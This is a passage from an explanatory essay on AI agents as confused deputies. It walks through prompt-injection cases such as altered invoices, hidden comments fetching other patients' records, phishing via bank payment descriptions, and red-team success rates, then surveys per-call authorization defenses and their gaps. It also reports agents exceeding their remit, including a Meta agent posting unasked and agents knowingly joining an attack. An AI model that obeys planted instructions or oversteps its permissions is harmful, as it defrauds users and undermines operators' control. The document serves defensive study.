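Hardy's basic idea covers both, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. *After the identity fix*, a commentary in SC Media, describes an agent that reads a PDF with hidden instructions, changes a customer's email address and triggers a password reset. Every credential is valid and the record of who delegated what to whom is intact, but nobody asked for the change.

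Surapani and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that under the object-capability discipline "the confused deputy cannot arise", because untrusted content has no way to borrow *unrelated* authority. That restriction would keep the assistant from deleting Alice's files because of the altered invoice, but it would not stop the theft, which needs only the authority to pay that Alice gave the assistant for this job. A capability that could pay only account 5512 would stop the theft, but somebody would have to choose the account before the model reads the invoice.

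Confusion about instructions is also hard to define precisely enough for a program to check. Siu and colleagues imagine an ideal judge, *Hₐ*, which returns 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 if it doesn't. They consider a shopping agent that reads a recipe page containing the words "use payment method ending in 9876". They count following this instruction as a violation even though *Hₐ* = 1, since only the user should choose how to pay. But their combined definition of a secure action permits following an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever *Hₐ* = 1, so the purchase passes unless their separate rule about information flows blocks it. The altered invoice could also pass, because a payment of £420 towards an invoice for £420 looks very much like what Alice wanted.

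### What happens between the model's output and the payment

So far the example has assumed that the harness runs whatever call the model writes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) checks whether real software does this. The June 2026 audit covers the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services.

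In the older LangChain design, a parser turns the model's output into a tool name and an input. The dispatcher looks up the name in a table of available tools and runs the matching tool. LangGraph does much the same. The shared code for tools usually checks that the input has the right shape, for instance that an amount is a number, and then calls the tool. Mellafe Zuvic found no default step between the check and the call that tests the actual values against a policy. Programmers can attach callbacks that observe each call, but a callback's return value does not reliably block the call. They can also add a step that asks a person for approval, but the library does not include one by default.

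LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then calls it with the values the model supplied. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and does not treat the attempt as a security event.

Stripe's toolkit has more protection, because a developer can list the actions an agent may take and issue a restricted key that allows only some operations. But within those limits, the public code forwards the model's choice of customer, amount and currency without checking whether a particular transaction is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

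All three products therefore control which tools the model can call, but none authorizes each call by default. With Alice's assistant, the software would check that `pay` is an available tool, that the account is text and that the amount is a number. Both `pay("5512", 420)` and `pay("8090", 420)` pass these checks.

Mellafe Zuvic also tested the LangChain path against a simulated merchant, using a fixed output in place of a manipulated model. The output called for changing the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, but ScopeGate, a checking program Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the identical call. Because the output was fixed, the test shows how the harness handles a bad call, not how often models produce one. Mellafe Zuvic measured that frequency separately on 27 models.

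The audit applies to particular versions of the code and to default settings, and Mellafe Zuvic does not describe the results as vulnerabilities in the products. That description would be odd, because a general-purpose library has no information about which accounts Alice's firm pays, and an ordinary programming language will also call `pay` with any values it is given. But in an ordinary program, a programmer has decided where those values come from. Here they come from a model that has just read an invoice, and a developer who accepts the defaults may not notice that nothing else in the system checks whether the payment is allowed.

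### Is the fault in the model or in the harness?

David C places the weakness in the model, while the audit places it in the surrounding software. Quarkslab, a security company, shares the audit's view without qualification, writing that the confused deputy problem "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". It built a deliberately flawed medical assistant to illustrate this.

The assistant ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and had a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number. A tester logged in as patient 1, asked for patient 2's records and got them. Quarkslab then added an instruction to open only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the tester gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment saying that the analysis required patient 2's full history, the model fetched the records again.

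The repair added a few lines of ordinary code to the tool, which now compared the requested patient number with the logged-in patient's and refused the request if they differed. Quarkslab also offered a shorter version in which the tool takes no patient number and always fetches the logged-in patient's records. After the repair, the hidden comment failed even under the original, weaker instructions.

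This convincingly demonstrates a problem with authority. Patient 1 had no right to patient 2's records. The tool should have used the login identity already available to the system, which required no improvement in the model.

The same repair would not protect Alice's £420, because the tool could confirm that she is logged in and that the money is hers and still make the payment to account 8090. A programmer also can't remove the account number from the call, since Alice pays many suppliers and her login doesn't identify which one she means to pay. Someone would have to give the harness more information, such as a list of her suppliers' accounts. The harness could then refuse the payment even if the invoice had completely fooled the model.

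A language model with no tools has no authority to misuse, so it isn't a deputy, however easily text can mislead it. It becomes one when a developer connects it to a tool such as `pay` and lets its output decide the arguments. Confusion about authority is then a fault in the harness, which can track who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. Confusion about instructions starts in the model, but the harness determines how much harm it can do. "By construction" accurately describes an agent that reads strangers' text, holds a harmful tool, and has nothing outside the model checking its calls. It is less accurate for agents in general, because developers choose which tools an agent holds and whether anything checks its calls, and they can sometimes keep strangers' text away from it.

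### What has happened outside the laboratory

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts*, they started a password reset, told the assistant to change the account's email address, and received a confirmation code and a reset link at their own address. Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April, and that Meta discovered it on 31 May (Maine Attorney General, *Data Breach Notices*, 2026). The total may include some people who reset their own passwords, since Meta gave this as the reason its count for Nebraska was an upper bound.

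The Decoder reports that a security site called this a textbook confused deputy. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, more specifically attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. It maintains that the support tool "functioned as intended". Meta had reasons to describe the failure narrowly, but the label fits either description, because the attackers had no right to reset those passwords and the system used its own right to do so on their behalf.

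If Meta's explanation is correct, though, the language model was almost incidental. The attackers made a plain request rather than hiding instructions in a document, and a web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent them the same link. Meta planned to repair the check on email addresses, which is the kind of repair Quarkslab recommends.

Documented cases of confusion about instructions come more often from tests than from actual thefts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put instructions for the model in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the software fetched the description with the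 other transaction data, and the assistant could then show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Checking permissions would not have prevented this, because customers are entitled to see their own transactions.

Attackers are trying this on payments too. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). These pages are evidence of the attackers' intent, but they don't show that any agent has paid.

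A laboratory test by Lan and colleagues suggests that users may see little sign of a successful attack of this kind. They asked an agent to summarize a web page whose description, which browsers don't normally display, contained an instruction to send a secret key to an outside address. The agent leaked data in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the summary looked harmless. The agent used a small open model, and the researchers had placed the secret directly in its input, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger systems. The attack's invisibility doesn't depend on the model's size, though, and Alice's assistant could likewise report truthfully that it had paid £420.

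### Where the label stops fitting

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyze a question that a colleague had posted on a company forum, and the agent posted a reply without permission. Another employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours staff could access sensitive data they were not authorized to see, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Aviatrix, a security vendor, connected the incident with the confused deputy problem.

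The incident is only loosely connected to the confused deputy problem, because nobody who lacked authority was steering the agent and the exposure happened through the second employee's own permissions. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), said the agent had done nothing except answer a question. The agent was wrong to post the answer unasked, but if every harmful mistake by an agent makes it a confused deputy, the term no longer points to any particular remedy.

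Siu and colleagues keep such cases separate. In one of their examples, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes, and it looks through the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. The assistant has permission to read the records, and no outsider told it to. It did more than the job required, and a model that had learned to ignore every outsider's instructions could still do the same. Agents can even misuse their access knowingly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found agents that joined an attack while recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks.

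## The view that models can be trained to know whom to obey

The altered invoice costs Alice £420 only if the model treats a line in a supplier's document as though Alice had written it. The opposing view is that a model can learn not to do this. A new accounts clerk might pay account 8090 without checking, while an experienced one would telephone the printer first. On this view, confusion is a matter of degree. Forgers occasionally fool experienced clerks too, but people don't conclude that clerks are inherently confused deputies, and a model that reliably serves the right person isn't meaningfully confused either.

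Supporters of this view have a good answer to the comparison with Hardy's compiler, which could not learn. A language model can be trained, and its output can depend on where a sentence came from and what the user asked for. If its failures are errors of judgment, training can make them rarer.

Training may also help where outside checks work poorly. Even without a list of Alice's suppliers' accounts, a well-trained model might ignore the added line because printers' invoices don't normally contain instructions for payment software. It would do so in every product built on it, including those whose developers never changed the default settings. It could also keep its tools while reading strangers' documents, which the NCSC's advice to lower an agent's privileges would often prevent.

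### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, describes the main techniques in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Some developers have given their models an instruction hierarchy, which defines what the model should do when the system prompt (text that a product's maker places ahead of each conversation) conflicts with instructions from users or third parties. A typical hierarchy ranks the system prompt first, the user second, and tool output last. The model should treat tool output as information and not follow instructions in it.

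To learn whom to obey, a model needs some sign of where each passage came from. Harnesses generally label the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results, and some also alter outside text so that its origin is obvious throughout. Nothing forces the model to act on these labels, so it has to learn to.

Developers teach this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that can already read and write. For Alice's assistant, a training example might contain her request, the altered invoice and the output the developer wants, `pay("5512", 420)`. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that output more likely. With reinforcement learning, the developer instead lets the model attempt the job and rewards it for paying the printer rather than the thief. A simulated attacker can keep rewriting the invoice until the model fails, and the developer then trains the model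 on the versions that worked. The Frontier Model Forum lists this last method as an open research problem, because using it on a large scale requires better automated attackers and broader tests.

The training examples must also include outside instructions that the model should follow. A model trained only to ignore outsiders might refuse to bake at the temperature in a recipe or to pay the amount on a genuine invoice.

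A ranking by source doesn't clearly cover text that a user pastes in but somebody else wrote. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak spot as text that staff paste in, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling of pasted text among the behaviors that call for different prompting. A plausible explanation is that pasted text is labeled as coming from the user. If Alice copies the invoice into her message, a model that has learned to obey Alice may also follow the thief's instructions in the invoice.

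### What attackers achieved against Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has unusually detailed results. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes it as moderately more capable.

The security company Gray Swan ran the first test in the table below, using 1,804 attacks it selected from public competitions because they worked against many models. The rate for this test is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts. For the other tests, the table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

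| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | not reported |
| Operating a computer's screen, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
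| Coding, earlier adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

The safeguards are separate software. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in the browsing test Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Models have made real progress at this. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on the strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and the rate for most others was between 24% and 53%. On tasks that used tools, as Alice's assistant does, Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. Screen operation has improved especially quickly. VentureBeat reported that in February a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in that setting, and that attackers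 succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. The September result of 2 scenarios out of 14 is much lower, though the attacker may not have been identical.

The title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic. Anthropic had reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios. On the September browsing test, attacks on Opus 5 again all failed with the safeguards on, but 2.09% of attempts succeeded with them off. The surrounding software therefore provides at least some of the protection.

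The coding results are less encouraging. The earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, with Opus 5 unchanged. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since it practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. That is a reasonable defense of the model, but it also means that the low rates elsewhere depend on how good the attacker was.

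Fable 5.1's coding figures cover two models, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request that trips Anthropic's cybersecurity filter. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on a request that the older model answered. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests without a single failure. This is the document's best evidence for the training view, but it has two limitations. Gray Swan trains these attackers on earlier Claude models, so nobody had yet optimized one against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also answered only the requests that the filter let through, which may have contained easier attacks. Users' security still depends on both models, since either may answer a request.

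### Twenty-seven models from several companies

Many businesses run agents on cheaper models because an agent may call its model thousands of times a day. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which instructions were planted in material the models read. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials, and the 15 flagships did so in 18.9%.

A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the model output an unauthorized tool call or reproduced a planted marker. The test software kept anything from leaving the sandbox, so these successes were attempts rather than breaches, and a real harness might have blocked some of the calls. The two means also lack a paired confidence interval, so it is unclear how much the threefold gap depends on the particular models and attacks chosen.

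Rates also differed within the groups. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air attempted the action every time. Among the flagships, gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did and glm-5.2 did so in 8.7% of trials, but the group's mean implies that the other 13 averaged about 21%, and some were much higher. Google's cheaper gemini-3.1-flash-lite had a rate of 98%, although it is from the same generation as gemini-3.1-pro-preview. These results would be very surprising if all language models were equally unable to separate instructions from data, but they don't establish whether training, size or something else made the difference.

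Cheaper models can also be resistant. Claude Sonnet 5, which is cheaper than Fable 5.1, did better on Anthropic's browsing test, where 0.28% of attacks succeeded before safeguards were applied. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

Wording can matter more than the choice of model. In separate trials, Mellafe Zuvic compared crude injections with ones that presented the same harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. The more plausible wording raised the injections' success rate from 0% to 57% for gemma-3-12b-it and from 3% to 46% for mistral-large. Testing only the crude version would have made gemma-3-12b-it look immune. But for Latam-GPT, an adaptation of Meta's Llama for Latin America, the rate rose in English and fell in Spanish, from 24% to 4%.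 All these attacks came from one author's collection, and each took place in a single exchange. Still, the line in Alice's invoice is the plausible kind, because it concerns the payment she asked for.

### One-tenth of a percent

Suppose each hostile document has a 0.1% chance of misleading a model, roughly Fable 5.1's rate for one attempt in Gray Swan's test. Over 100,000 hostile documents, the expected number of successes is

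*100,000 × 0.001 = 100.*

If those 100,000 hostile documents were all altered invoices for £420, the thieves would receive about £42,000. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, an agent would have to read a billion documents to encounter that many. A company that handles a few thousand invoices a year, mostly from honest suppliers, might never see a successful attack, and might lose less to attacks than to human error.

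The sum changes when an attacker can retry. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

With *p* at 0.1%, this gives 1.5% after 15 attempts, 50% after about 700 and 95% after about 3,000. Software can write and send 3,000 variations of an invoice at very little cost.

Attempts on the same target aren't independent, so the formula can overstate the failure rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that older model's failure rate on a Gray Swan test as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The gap is probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others are nearly impossible, so further attempts at the hard ones rarely succeed.

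But an average success rate of 0.1% includes many attacks that hardly ever work, and an attacker who has tested them will discard those. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes it. If the remaining attack works half the time, sending it to 100,000 agents produces about 50,000 successes, not the 100 that the average would predict. The attacker can do much of the testing in private, since anyone can pay to use the same public model, though without Alice's particular harness and safeguards.

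An ordinary software fault is also rarely triggered until somebody finds it, after which they can trigger it reliably. A programmer can usually remove the fault, but training a model further may stop the known attack while leaving a reworded one effective.

### Training with limits outside the model

Critics add that attackers have repeatedly beaten published defenses by adapting to them. Anthropic itself cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, *The attacker moves second*, for this finding. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

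Developers reply that a trained model can be combined with limits around it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits on tools and actions that no text in the model's input can override, and advises against relying on detection alone. It also warns that fixed limits may make an agent less useful, and suggests adding classifiers and other methods that work only most of the time. Training is therefore one layer of protection in the developers' guidance, which does not go as far as claiming that a sufficiently trained model needs no outside limits.

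How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first. If a model misses 1% of attacks and an independent filter misses 1%, both miss only one in 10,000. Anthropic's probes helped much less than that against the stronger coding attacker. They cut successful attempts on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. A list of approved accounts would refuse account 8090 however many times the attacker tried. The list wouldn't stop Alice from overpaying a genuine supplier because of an altered invoice, but a model that ignored the alteration would.

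A fair test of whether training is enough without such a list would use an attacker trained against the model on sale and any older model that sometimes answers in its place. The attacks would include plausible wording and pasted text. The testers would also have to measure ordinary work at the same time, since a model that ignored every document would resist all injections but be useless for paying invoices.

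The test would need to be very large. When *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about *3/n*, at 95% confidence. Fable 5.1's 2,826 clean answers are therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.1%, the rate that produced a hundred bad payments above. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attacks without a success, and the result would apply only to attackers no better than the one tested. Opus 5's results against the two coding attackers show how quickly such a figure can go out of date. For a tool that moves money, records from actual use would be more persuasive, provided they included the number of hostile documents the agent had read as well as the number of payments that went wrong.

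## The view that every tool call must be authorized on its own

Some security researchers think every tool with real effects needs an outside check, like the list of approved accounts. Under this approach, called per-call authorization, giving an assistant the `pay` tool does not give it permission to make any particular payment. Each time the model writes a call, ordinary software outside the model should check the account and amount in that call before allowing the payment.

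Complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder included among their design principles in 1975, requires a system to check every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply this rule when a tool call leaves the model. They would check the call against a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where each piece of content came from. If Bob, whose limit is £100, asks the firm's assistant to pay the genuine £420 invoice, the first record is enough to refuse him. If Alice asks and the model proposes account 8090, the first record shows nothing wrong, and only the second shows that the number came from a supplier's document. A check that uses both records could therefore deal with confusion about authority and confusion about instructions.

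The check also works regardless of why the model wrote the bad call. Mellafe Zuvic points out that someone who tampers with a model's training could plant a phrase that triggers an unauthorized payment, and that finding such a backdoor is still an open research problem. Checking each call would block that payment, just as it would block one caused by an altered invoice.

### The invoice at ScopeGate

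ScopeGate is the program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to fill the gap found in the audit of agent frameworks. It sits between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. An operator writes the policy in advance. Suppose Alice's firm allows `pay` to send money to accounts 5512 and 7304, sets a ceiling of £500, and requires an idempotency key, which is a label that lets a payment service recognize a request it has already received. ScopeGate then takes each call through five stages:

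| Stage | What must be true | A call that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the policy covers this tool | `close_account("5512")` |
| Allowed values | each restricted argument is on its list | `pay("8090", 420)` |
| Money ceiling | the amount is a finite number from 0 to 500 | `pay("5512", 42000)` |
| Idempotency | trusted software has supplied a key | `pay("5512", 420)` with no key |
| Default deny | every check has passed without an error | any call that makes the checking code fail |

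With a key, `pay("5512", 420)` passes and the printer gets the money. The thief's version fails at the second stage however persuasive the invoice is, because the list of accounts is in a file that the model can't change. Mellafe Zuvic allows no part of the policy to come from a model's output, even while the operator is drafting it. A model that could propose additions to the list might add 8090 for the same reason that it tried to pay that account.

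ScopeGate checks only the arguments the operator thought to restrict. If `pay` also accepted a currency and the policy didn't mention it, the model could send 420 Kuwaiti dinars, which are worth far more than £420. The list of approved accounts is also the same for every task. A firm with 40 suppliers would have 40 accounts on it, and ScopeGate would let a payment meant for the printer go to any of them.

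Mellafe Zuvic tried to get 48 unauthorized calls past ScopeGate using tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and misspelled tool names, and none succeeded. An earlier version had failed one of these tests by accepting NaN ("not a number") as an amount. It refused only amounts greater than the ceiling, and any such comparison with NaN is false. The current version requires the amount to be within the range, so it refuses NaN. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and was given the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with nine garbled calls and two legitimate ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

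The samples are small, and one person wrote the program, the policy and the attacks. These limits matter less for the bypass tests than they would for tests of a model. ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy, so the bypass tests can reveal mistakes like the one with NaN but don't estimate a failure rate. The ten legitimate calls give only a rough estimate of how often ScopeGate refuses legitimate requests, since the result is consistent with a it refusing a quarter of them. They also show little about how well it would work for a firm that takes on new suppliers every week.

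### How much the values matter

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) provides better evidence that values need checking. It uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks like the one on Alice's invoice, where the agent calls the right tool with the wrong recipient. Its defense restricts which tools an agent may use for a task, at what stage and how many times, and also checks where sensitive arguments came from.

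In tests on Llama 3.3 70B with a mixture of planted instructions and false memories, 45.4% of attacks succeeded without any defense. Restricting tools, using every part of ToolFence except the checks on argument values, roughly halved that rate to 24.0%. Adding the value checks reduced it to 5.1% and barely changed how often the agent completed its users' tasks under attack (44.3% with the checks and 45.0% without them).

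ToolFence writes separate rules for each task, based on the user's request. For Alice, it could require the account number to come from the printer's invoice. That would stop an unrelated email from supplying account 8090, but the thief altered the invoice itself. If the invoice reaches the agent as one block of text, both account numbers come from the approved source. ToolFence could tell them apart only if the software that reads invoices returned the printer's account in a separate field.

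### AgentCap's token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine a check on each call with a signed token. When the model proposes a call, software around the tools sends it to a policy engine. If the engine approves, it issues a token, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool. Under their sample banking policy, the token for Alice's payment would have these 13 fields:

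| Field | Value for Alice's payment |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | a unique label |
| Agent | Alice's assistant |
| Action | write |
| Resource | `bank_account/transfers` |
| Declared intent | `pay_bill` |
| Session | the current one |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | permission to read the balance |
| Forbidden-combination groups | `financial_write` |
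| Audit reference | the record of this decision |

The engine's digital signature makes any later change to these fields detectable. Before issuing the token, the engine requires all of the following:

1. AgentCap has not cut the agent off for earlier suspicious behavior.
2. The operator's catalog includes the requested capability.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient, have an acceptable source.
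4. The operator permits the declared intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens from the same session for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds in that session.

The call budget limits how many times the agent can use the token. Here the budget is one, so a second payment needs a new token and another round of checks. A limit like this doesn't distinguish Alice's payment from a thief's. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested a simpler system that limited only time and number of calls, it let eight calls through before the budget ran out.

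The declared intent doesn't distinguish them either, because the model supplies it, and an assistant fooled by the invoice would also declare that it was paying a bill. The compiler similarly made Tymshare's "switch hats" call to announce whose authority it was using.

Alice's protection therefore depends mostly on the third condition. The operator marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and selected fields in the firm's records, and marks free text from outside as untrusted. AgentCap tracks which values came from each source. It refuses a protected argument whose value comes only from untrusted content, but accepts a value that also appears in a trusted source.

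If the firm's supplier records give the printer's account as 5512, AgentCap will allow the payment to 5512 and refuse the one to 8090. But if the printer is a new supplier and its account number appears only on the invoice, AgentCap will refuse both payments. Alice would then have to add the account to the records or type it into her request. If she instead pastes the whole altered invoice into her request, both numbers come from a trusted source.

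Li and colleagues found a failure of this kind in ToolFence, which accepted five of 285 unauthorized proposals in a test. All five came from a task in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. They regard this as a basic limitation of judging a value by its source.

A value can also appear to come from a more trusted source over time, as when the assistant saves 8090 in an address book and reads it back the next day. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a rule that prevents such a reappearance from erasing the value's original source. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking values through an agent's long-term memory to future work.

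The paper doesn't discuss how a thief who failed to steal Alice's money could still lower the trust score enough to stop her assistant from paying her suppliers. The score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or suspicious outcome multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so one refused call would lower the score to 0.56 and block all payments until the assistant had recorded 79 normal outcomes.

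### Passing a token to another agent

Suppose Alice's assistant supervises a second agent that handles payments. AgentCap lets it give that worker a token derived from its own, if the operator's rules allow delegation between these types of agent. The two agents must belong to the same session. If *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the call budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed, the worker's token must satisfy

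*a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.*

A worker therefore cannot get a longer-lasting token or a larger budget than its supervisor has, and the chain must eventually end because *d* falls at every step. The gateway checks each signature back to the token that the policy engine issued. In controlled tests, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session.

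This is a limited form of attenuation. The word processor's read-only wrapper, described earlier, limited what the spell checker could do to a file. AgentCap's supervisor can reduce how often and for how long the worker may act, but these rules don't let it narrow authority over all transfers to authority to pay only the printer. The budget rule also compares each worker's budget only with the supervisor's, so on its own it would let a supervisor with a budget of five give three workers a budget of five each. Limiting the total would require a shared count.

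### Tests on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 cases that pair a task with an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, to which they added 51 without attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent still completed the user's task.

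| Model and test | Attack success without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are mainly of historical interest. With GPT-5.4, AgentCap stopped every attack in both collections. When there was no attack, it reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.4 completed by seven of 97 on AgentDojo (7.2 percentage points) and three of 51 on InjecAgent (5.9 points). Some of that difference may be chance, because the researchers ran each test only once. They also turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which may have made it easier to fool. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond.

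The attacks that succeeded against the older model, GPT-4o, show what AgentCap doesn't stop. Some were designed only to make the model write something misleading to the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect or a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. GPT-5.4's tool calls went through the same kind of check, so its perfect score is probably partly due to the model's own resistance.

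The tests also used the benchmarks' own attacks, which nobody adapted to AgentCap's rules. The researchers wrote those rules from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and did not change them during the tests. This kept the researchers from fitting the rules to the attacks, but they knew which legitimate tasks the rules had to allow, whereas a real operator has to allow for requests that nobody has made yet.

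That advantage also affects the comparison with Progent, an earlier defense in which the agent's own model writes the policy while the agent runs. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. Progent often blocked legitimate calls because its model hadn't anticipated the values they would need. AgentCap also had a lower attack success rate, but the comparison partly reflects the difference between researchers' carefully written rules and those GPT-4o generated during the run.

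### When the rules don't foresee a call

An agent often discovers a necessary step only after it has started work. If the rules don't cover that step, a strict check will refuse it. ToolFence sends the call to a separate language model, which reviews it and adds a rule if it approves. Without that reviewer, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack in the Llama test, fewer than the 40.1% it completed with no defense. Attack success hardly changed, at 4.8% without the reviewer and 5.1% with it.

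Mellafe Zuvic's rule against model-generated policies would exclude this reviewer. The Llama results suggest that such strictness can sacrifice a lot of useful work for little extra safety, but the reviewer did worse against patient attackers. In one set of tests on Qwen3-max, attackers spread their instructions over several records so that each harmful step looked like part of the job. ToolFence reduced their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, and Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to overly broad approvals.

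Other designs give a model less influence. In *ActGov* (2026), the model only extracts facts, such as where an argument came from, and fixed rules determine whether the call is allowed. *Agentao* (2026) lets the system allow a call, refuse it, or ask a person.

A series of permitted calls can also do harm that isn't visible in any single call. ScopeGate's £500 ceiling would not stop eleven payments of £499 to an approved account, each with its own key, totaling £5,489. AgentCap's call budget would not stop them either, because it applies to a single token and each payment gets a new one. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

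*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a check that remembers what an agent has already done. It might forbid an agent to send anything outside the company once it has read a confidential file, even though both actions are normally allowed. It could also change a call's arguments, narrow the agent's authority or refer the matter to a person. Tallam has built and measured only the core of this system and has not tested it on a live agent.

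AgentCap's forbidden combinations serve a similar purpose, but rules about combinations can conflict. In a customer-service policy with only eight capabilities, AgentCap's analysis program found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required something that another prohibited. Hardy had the same trouble with the rules for opening files at Tymshare. AgentCap's program can at least find such conflicts before anyone uses the policy.

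### Two meanings of "capability"

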